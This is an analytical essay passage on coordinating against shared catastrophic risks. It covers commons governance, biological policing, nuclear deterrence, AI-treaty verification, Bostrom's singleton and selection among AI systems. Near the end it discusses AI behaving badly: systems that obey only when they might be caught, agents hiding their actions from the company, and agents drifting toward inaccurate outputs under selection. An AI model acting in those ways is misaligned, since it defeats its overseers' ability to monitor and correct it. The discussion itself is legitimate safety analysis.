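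Three countries can differ in many ways, so a comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal is better evidence. Farmers ran 97 of the systems and the government ran 21. The government built its systems with concrete and steel, while the farmers used mud, stones and trees. At the far end of the channels, farmers grew the equivalent of 2.4 full crops a year on their own systems and 1.8 on the government's. Less water also reached the far end of government-owned systems, even after allowing for system size, slope, farmers' incomes and other sources of water.

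The farmers made rules about who could take water and who had to help with repairs, rather than appealing to conscience. Ostrom and colleagues find that users of a lasting commons generally also watch one another and punish rule-breakers. This evidence supports Hardin's remedy of "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", but contradicts his view that an outside authority has to supply it.

Ostrom (2000) says in *Reformulating the Commons* that many communities have governed their forests and fisheries well for long periods, while others have failed to prevent overuse. Ostrom and colleagues think success is more likely when people depend on the resource, can see its condition, already have some trust in each other, and can catch cheats with little effort.

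Extinction risk is a much harder case. Nobody can see how close the disaster is, and the billions of people involved have less in common than villagers do. A treaty also binds only the governments that consent to it, so some hold out for special privileges. Ostrom and colleagues point out that when many villages try different rules, some will make disastrous mistakes, but probably not all. People who ruined a pasture could once move to another. But if a disaster kills everyone on the planet, nobody can move away or learn from the mistake.

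### Bodies and beehives

Natural selection has produced some very effective controls on competition. An animal has two copies of most genes, and each egg or sperm normally has an equal chance of getting either. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype biases these odds. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Most of the mouse's other genes don't benefit from the bias but are harmed by the loss of offspring, so a mutation elsewhere that stops it can spread. In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genes to a parliament, because the many genes harmed by such a bias all benefit from suppressing it.

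Cancer cells multiply at the expense of their neighbours and usually die with the body. Healthy cells contain genes that stop them dividing or make them kill themselves if they are damaged. Elephants have about 20 copies of one such gene, while people have one, which may help explain why elephants seldom die of cancer despite their size. Bodies with weak controls died young and left fewer offspring. The controls work less well in old age, when dying has little effect on how many descendants an animal leaves.

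Honeybees police one another. A worker doesn't mate, but her unfertilised eggs can develop into males. Her relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to a son of the queen. To another worker's son it averages

1/8 + 1/(4n)

where n is the number of males with which the queen has mated. If n is 1, this comes to 3/8, so workers should prefer each other's sons to the queen's. But a honeybee queen mates with a dozen or so males, which reduces the figure to about 0.15. A worker therefore gains by laying eggs and also by stopping the others from doing so. Workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. About 7% of male eggs come from workers, but only about one adult male in a thousand does.

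*Biology and the Background of Moral Systems*, the first chapter of Alexander's 1987 book, attributes the harmony of the hive to workers having almost nothing to disagree about, since they all reproduce through the queen's offspring. But workers eat each other's eggs, which suggests that they do disagree about whose sons to raise, and that this policing keeps the disagreement from doing much damage. Policing works partly because a worker that eats another's egg makes room for a closer relative. A person who punishes a cheat, by contrast, often bears the burden alone while everyone else shares the benefit.

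### Fewer prizes to fight over

Alexander saw something similar in human societies and called it the levelling of reproductive opportunity. Imagine a village of 100 men and 100 women. If ten of the men have five wives each, only 50 women remain for the other 90 men, so at least 40 men will have no wife, and men have a great deal to fight over. If the law allows each man only one wife, the most successful man has much less to gain and the least successful is less likely to remain unmarried. Alexander thought that compulsory monogamy therefore made men more willing to cooperate, including as soldiers, and that graduated taxes, elections and universal schooling had related effects.

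On this account, monogamy spread largely through conquest, because unified nations beat divided ones. Alexander's main evidence is that the largest and most cohesive nations tend to have rules requiring monogamy. He admitted that nobody had explained how monogamy became the norm, or why societies of intermediate size so often allowed a few men to have many wives.

The body's defences against cancer became common because bodies with them outlasted those without. If Alexander is right, levelling helped nations in much the same way. The bees are a partial exception, because a worker can gain from policing even if her colony does no better than its neighbours. But Rankin and colleagues note that policing can evolve only in some settings, such as insect societies.

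Humanity as a whole has no rival to outlast. Alexander, in *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society*, found no evidence that people had ever behaved as a single cooperative population. The closest example he could suggest was the International Olympic Committee, which exists to get nations to compete. He thought global cooperation would be especially difficult because everyone has to give something up at first, and each group can see that it may have to give up more than others.

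### Brotherhood and deterrence

Alexander compared two ways of preventing nuclear war without a common enemy. People could extend the loyalty they feel towards their own group to all humanity, or each side could ensure that the other would lose more than it gained by attacking. He doubted universal brotherhood partly because he had heard peace activists preach love for everyone while treating their own government as the enemy. He thought brotherly love had always been strongest when people had someone to oppose, and had often served to build alliances.

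Deterrence fits the way nations have usually behaved, but with nuclear weapons it must never fail. Alexander worried about accidents, about weapons spreading to more countries, and about the few people who control them. A general who believed that God had ordained Russia's destruction might not be much deterred by the prospect of war. Alexander also took little comfort from the success of tit for tat, a strategy of copying the other side's last move, in computer tournaments, because it needs many rounds and a nuclear exchange might last only one.

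He noticed that both had been used to gain time or power in arms races, but neither had ever ended one. He hoped instead for a form of deterrence that ordinary citizens helped to control, combined with an ideal of brotherhood that would shame the worst offenders.

He also identified five partial brakes on the nuclear arms race:

- Officials may realise that military spending is making their country less secure.
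- Citizens may come to see their own government's weapons as the greatest threat to their families.
- Leaders may realise that even an unanswered nuclear attack would devastate the attacker, for example by changing the climate.
- Once each side can destroy the other in retaliation, a country loses little by falling behind, so it can stop building and spend the money on something else.
- Awareness of these dangers may lead rivals to talk more and deceive each other less.

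Retaliation strongly encourages restraint because it makes a lead less valuable, much as monogamy limits what a man can win. Suppose that in the two-rival game a lead were worth only 1.1 instead of 1.5, and falling behind were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. With a 10% risk per builder, a side would then expect 0.99 from building alone, so it would do slightly better to hold back with its rival. But a technology that could stop the other side from retaliating would remove this incentive. In the 1980s people feared that accurate missiles might do this, and some now expect advanced AI to do so.

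The same game explains Alexander's condition that everyone must expect to lose heavily, and about equally. At a 40% risk, a side that would get nothing in a disaster expects only 0.9 from building alone. Suppose another side has deep shelters and believes a disaster would leave it with 0.6. It expects 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.14 from building alone, so it builds. Anything that helps one country survive a disaster can therefore make the disaster more likely. Alexander saw this difficulty in efforts to make nuclear war less destructive, though it would be perverse to leave people unprotected to keep them afraid.

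### What cheating has to cost

At a 10% risk per builder, each side expects 1.35 if it builds alone and 1 if both hold back. A side that secretly breaks an agreement therefore gains 0.35. If the others catch it with probability d and impose a penalty F, cheating doesn't pay when

d × F > 0.35

The penalty is in the same units as the payoffs, and the cheat pays it before any disaster.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
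|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 35% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.40 |

At 70%, the penalty has to equal the loss from falling behind a rival, which is 0.5. At 25%, it has to exceed everything the cheat expects to have, so no penalty would be enough if extinction is the worst outcome a side can imagine.

**Sanctions** increase the penalty, but somebody has to impose them. When one family in the valley of 100 digs a channel through the dike, the other 99 together lose about 25 times what that family gains. They have ample reason to pay for a patrol, but each would prefer the others to pay. The Montreal Protocol partly solved this problem by having members restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Competing manufacturers inside the agreement could gain from that rule, which gave some of them a reason to support enforcement.

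A penalty must also come in time. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 despite years of outside pressure, and once it had the bomb, other countries had to be more careful about threatening it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. That would be a heavy penalty, but a government would have to recognise the bid before it succeeded, and a mistaken attack might start a war.

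**Shared benefits** can replace part of a penalty. Suppose each side receives an extra benefit b for keeping the agreement and loses it if caught cheating. With detection probability d and penalty F, cheating is worse than complying when d × (F + b) is above 0.35. If detection is 70% likely and the benefit is 0.3, a penalty just above 0.2 is enough. But the benefits may also help a side cheat. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

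Rivals could also agree that whoever develops a technology will share the gains, which would make a lead less valuable. But the winner might no longer need to honor the agreement.

Under **conditional commitments**, each side says it will hold back until it catches the other building, and then build too. A cheat who is caught early enough expects 0.81 instead of 1.35, so the chance of catching a cheat that early must exceed about 65% to make cheating worse than restraint without any other penalty. The threat is believable because, at this level of risk, a side whose rival is building does better to build as well.

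But carrying out the threat increases the chance of extinction from 10% to 19%, and a false alarm could lead a rival to carry it out. If the chance of an uncorrected false alarm were 2% each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 45%. Rivals therefore need a way to check an alarm before they act on it.

The conditions for an agreement to take effect also matter. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named countries. Several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it has never come into force. Requiring near-unanimous consent reassures countries that fear holding back alone, but it can let a single country block the agreement.

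### Finding out who is cheating

Detection can improve over time, as it has for underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 ban did not cover. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, built for the 1996 treaty, detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The remaining obstacles to that treaty are mostly political.

AI is harder to monitor than explosions, but training the largest models takes a lot of equipment. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, not counting cooling. Inspectors could look for data centres that large, though they couldn't tell just from finding one what it was doing.

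Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

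Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each check had an independent 30% chance of catching a cheat, three together would catch the cheat 66% of the time, just enough for the conditional commitment above, and all six would do so 88% of the time. But a government that controlled the data centres and could imprison whistleblowers might defeat several checks at once.

Inspectors also have to work quickly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model long delays in detection can undo a slow pace of development. They can't rely on a company's own records if its AI agents can hide their actions from the company, which evaluators found was possible at OpenAI.

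A state may also refuse inspectors to hide a weakness, even if it has kept the agreement. Alexander's 1987 book draws on a model by the biologist Geoffrey Parker, in which each animal in a contest benefits from exaggerating its strength. If two rivals knew each other's strength exactly, the temporarily stronger one might use its advantage before losing it. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that a data centre had obeyed the rules without revealing what it had been doing or how good its models were.

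Even a good inspection system could become obsolete. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, then even without better chips, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years and 24 in eight, few enough to fit in a single rack.

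## Would restraint survive many generations of selection?

An agreement has to keep working for its founders' descendants. If restraint means having fewer children, each generation may contain fewer people willing to practise it. Hardin feared that conscience would decline in the same way. Suppose a reckless type and a cautious type start in equal numbers, and the reckless type grows 5% faster per generation. Whether the cautious type dies out depends on whether disasters caused by the reckless type also kill cautious people.

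### Shared and separate risks

Suppose that as long as any reckless people exist, there is a 10% risk in each generation that they kill everyone. In worlds that survive, the risk does not slow the spread of the reckless type.

Now suppose that people live in many separate settlements, each containing only one type, and that a reckless settlement's disaster kills nobody outside it. Reckless settlements still grow 5% faster, but a tenth of them die out in each generation, so the reckless population shrinks on average to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 of its previous size. If the cautious population holds steady, it eventually outnumbers the reckless one without any agreement, inspectors or foresight.

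| Risk per generation | Reckless share after 50 generations | Chance that anyone is alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, shared by everyone | 92% | 0.5% |
| 10%, separate for each reckless settlement | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 2% separate and 8% shared | 81% | 1.5% |

The last row shows that only the separate part of a risk holds the reckless type back. That part has to exceed about 4.8% to outweigh a 5% gain. A farsighted farmer who wanted only descendants would use the same threshold to decide whether to cut a channel, so selection among separate settlements can produce her caution in creatures without foresight.

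The result also depends on the types living apart. If every settlement were half reckless, cautious people would die alongside their reckless neighbours, and the reckless type would gain 5% on the cautious type in every settlement that survived.

### Would spreading into space separate the risks?

If ten self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destroying themselves in a generation, the chance that all ten did so in the same generation would be one in ten billion. But if they also shared a 1% risk per generation of being destroyed together, founding more settlements wouldn't reduce that risk, and over 50 generations it would add up to about a 40% chance of extinction.

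A settlement is safe from a disaster elsewhere only if it can live without outside supplies and the disaster can't reach it. A self-sufficient settlement would survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth, but a disease might arrive on the next ship, and a hostile AI might arrive as a signal. The same flaw could destroy every settlement that relied on the same technology. Bostrom's list of dangers includes high-energy physics experiments. If one started a destructive process that spread at nearly the speed of light, nobody in its path would have any warning.

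People would also have to survive until the settlements could manage alone. If that took ten generations, with a 10% shared risk of extinction in each, their chance of surviving that long would be about 35%.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes what might happen if nobody coordinated the expansion. He imagines a wave of colonists a million years from now, when technology has almost stopped improving and everyone has much the same equipment. Useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars, with very little in between. Colonists send out seeds, which might be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship. A seed that reaches an empty oasis builds up an economy there until it can send out seeds of its own.

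In Hanson's model, whoever expands fastest reaches the best oases first, so after many generations only the fastest strategies remain at the leading edge. Colonists there spend little on luxuries and don't care what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave. They also accept journeys so dangerous that, on average, only one seed from each oasis settles another. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, which he would consider very good for a forecast that far ahead.

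Many risks on this frontier are separate, because a seed that breaks up in flight kills only its own passengers. Such losses average out, so colonists tolerate them. Hanson thinks they might be less tolerant of a danger common to a whole region. This fits the theory of aggregate risk, because colonists from other regions would survive and could take over the empty oases. But this argument gives no reason to expect caution about a danger to the whole frontier, and such dangers might exist. In Hanson's model, invading a settled oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, but colonists might have enough resources for long-range weapons that simply destroyed one.

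Some colonists would fall too far behind to catch up and settle where they were. Since they could repel invaders, selection would for a long time have little influence on how they lived, so some of them might be cautious.

Anyone who wanted to impose restraint on the frontier would have to act early. While the region around Earth is still growing and inventing things, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break its rules. Once its growth slows, the fastest colonists will be out of reach.

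### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control this kind of selection. His main question is whether competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, even without a sudden disaster, rather than whether humans would go extinct. In one scenario, minds that run on computers outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody is conscious. In another, workers who never stop for music, friendship or play come to dominate.

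The same reasoning applies to any trait that puts people at a disadvantage, including restraint about shared risks. If only some people have the trait, their share of the population shrinks with each generation. Bostrom sees two ways to prevent this. People could stop competitors without the trait from arising, or they could arrange society so that the trait is no longer a disadvantage.

Bostrom thinks it isn't feasible to stop such competitors from arising. Computer-based minds could check their copies for errors, and doctors could scan embryos for unwanted mutations. But people also change through learning and new ideas, and enhancements to their minds might combine in unexpected ways. Preventing all such change might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to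 remove them from the population.

The remaining option is to change which traits selection favours. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind that people value. It would need to suppress only those competitors that would leave the valued kinds with nowhere to live. Bostrom doubts that individuals could achieve this by spending their own money. Their descendants might come to want other things, more efficient competitors might rob them, and each person would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

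A single country couldn't keep up such a policy, because it would grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about growth. If it fell behind by 1% per generation, its size relative to theirs would halve in about 70 generations, and it might abandon the policy much sooner if it saw this coming. A singleton wouldn't face this problem, because it has no rivals.

A singleton might have to do less to prevent extinction than to solve Bostrom's main problem. Protecting leisure would mean offsetting an advantage that hard workers have in almost everything they do, while protecting the species might only require banning a few dangerous technologies, and the singleton could still let people compete over the rest. It would have less room for error, though, because it could reverse a gradual loss of leisure but not an extinction.

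Bostrom also asks what would happen if rival groups fought. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, and the winning alliance would then be a singleton. This assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. Bostrom admits that the assumption is not innocuous, and it excludes the main danger to a species trying to avoid extinction.

### Other ways to escape competition

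Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers when people could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory, and eventually almost everyone had to farm.

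Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong cooperation between independent powers, or a technology of defence so good that each group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

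Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. If they were 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum would be 21%. To get it below 1% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to be more than 78% confident in each remedy. (Assadi gives no estimates of his own. The formula also assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct first.)

He accepts that competition seems weaker today, since most people live well above subsistence and many countries keep rules that put them at a disadvantage. But he thinks this may not last. If growth stops while populations keep rising, people will have less to spare, and if technology stops changing, selection will have time to favour whatever works best.

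Strong defence is appealing because it needs no agreement. Some of the Andaman Islanders remained hunter-gatherers partly because farmers couldn't reach them for a long time. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Some of the writers Assadi cites suggest that groups with costly values could compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and then live as they liked. That might work for art or leisure, which can be postponed, but not for restraint about shared risks, because competing as hard as anyone would mean taking those risks.

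Strong defence could still make such risks less tempting. A state that lost nothing by falling behind would have little reason to build a weapon that might kill its own people. But if another state built one anyway, defences against invasion wouldn't help.

### Could a singleton last, and should it?

Competition would continue inside a singleton. If reckless people gained 5% per generation and officials caught half of them, the penalty would have to reduce the descendants of those caught by nearly 10% in every generation to cancel the advantage. Officials would also compete for power, and some might gain it by protecting offenders. Assadi notes that no government has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

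He suggests that advanced AI could help a civilisation preserve its values, because AI systems needn't die and people could reset them if their goals drifted. For a singleton spread across many stars, Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Checks on each new generation would improve with technology, and the probability of defection would approach zero.

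The singleton's chance of failing in each generation also has to fall quickly. If it is 1% in the first generation and halves in each one after that, the singleton has a better than 98% chance of lasting forever. If it is 1/101 in the first generation, 1/102 in the second, and so on, it still approaches zero, but the singleton has only a 10% chance of lasting 900 generations and is certain to fail eventually. A growing civilisation also contains more potential defectors in each generation, so each defector has to become more reliable just to keep the total risk constant.

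A singleton would also make its mistakes everywhere at once, so the case for one is strongest for dangers that distance can't contain. For those dangers, it might still be an improvement, because it would avoid the unilateralist's curse. If ten independent actors each had a 5% chance of misjudging a deadly technology, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would build it. A singleton with no better judgement than any one of them would build it only 5% of the time. But if a mistake would destroy only the settlement that made it, ten independent settlements would almost never all be lost, and the survivors could learn from the others' mistakes. A singleton that imposed one policy on all ten would lose them all 5% of the time.

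Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors might decay, as firms and legal systems do. Bostrom's singleton could keep some of the benefits of variety by allowing experiments and intervening only when an experiment threatened its constitution.

The worst outcome might be a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world where its rulers could see a better way of life. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more stable. It might also be quite good at preventing extinction, because banning new technology would protect the rulers too. But few people who want humanity to survive have that future in mind.

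Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make permanent global oppression more likely, and he doesn't claim that anyone should try to create one now. He says it could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code that people enforced. It might do little beyond enforcing a few basic laws. A limited mandate would reduce the risk of oppression, but a body strong enough to stop every group on Earth from building a dangerous technology would probably be strong enough to exceed its mandate.

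### Cooperation without a world government

Assadi thinks it may be more promising to strengthen cooperation between independent powers. His example, from Ostrom's work, is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, to prevent overfishing, they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places, then moved along one place each day so that everyone had a turn at each. They enforced these rules themselves.

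States could give each other some assurance by paying large deposits into a fund, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. More speculatively, rivals might build machines together to enforce an agreement automatically, if each could be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it could be to rule out tampering. Contestants had to write software that would secretly cheat while appearing to check whether objects were nuclear weapons due for dismantling. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a weapon.

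A lasting agreement, like a singleton, has to stop anyone from gaining by leaving it. Bostrom would count an alliance that achieved this permanently as a singleton, so he and Assadi differ partly over words. But if the members keep their own armies and governments, they can resist a tyrannical majority and can also cheat on the agreement.

### When the descendants are artificial

Selection could act much faster on AI systems than on people. A reckless type that began as 1% of a population and grew 5% faster per generation than the rest would make up half of it after about 94 generations. That would take more than 2,000 years for people, but only about three months for AI systems if their generations lasted a day.

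Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection would favour selfish AI. Selection only requires that individuals vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that some kinds leave more copies than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet these conditions, because companies and armed forces will adopt whatever systems help them beat their rivals. A system that obeys the law only when it might get caught breaking it has more options than one that always obeys, so it will tend to do better and people will copy it more. Companies will also hand more and more decisions to AI to save money, until people have little influence over what the next generation of AI is like. Hendrycks thinks that careful design, limits on what AI systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation could counteract these pressures.

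Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that domestic dogs meet the same conditions for natural selection. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people chose which dogs could reproduce. AI developers likewise choose which systems to build, release and discard, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

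Competition can make technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. But poor safety at one airline mostly threatens that airline's own survival, and other airlines carried on after Pan Am failed. If an AI system killed everyone, no customers would be left to choose a safer one.

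Breeders can also get traits they didn't intend. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which 20 AI agents at a time answered arithmetic problems. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents paid only for the amount of text they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

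The agents didn't know the payment rules, so they couldn't have been scheming. Agents that wrote less paid less, but they also made more mistakes. Random rewriting doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either, because accuracy drifted upwards when there was no selection, though that change was not statistically significant.

This experiment gives some support to each side. The researchers controlled all reproduction, and when they penalised wrong answers, they got accurate agents. But developers can penalise only the faults they notice. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which writing less was known to reduce accuracy, and bad arithmetic is very different from selfishness. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often competition would produce dangerous AI.

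People may also lose some of their control over how AI reproduces. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, though people will decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing power. Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI systems beyond human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such systems might foresee a disaster that would destroy them all, but foresight may not be enough to prevent it, because the hundred farsighted farmers could also foresee disaster and each still did better by cutting a channel.
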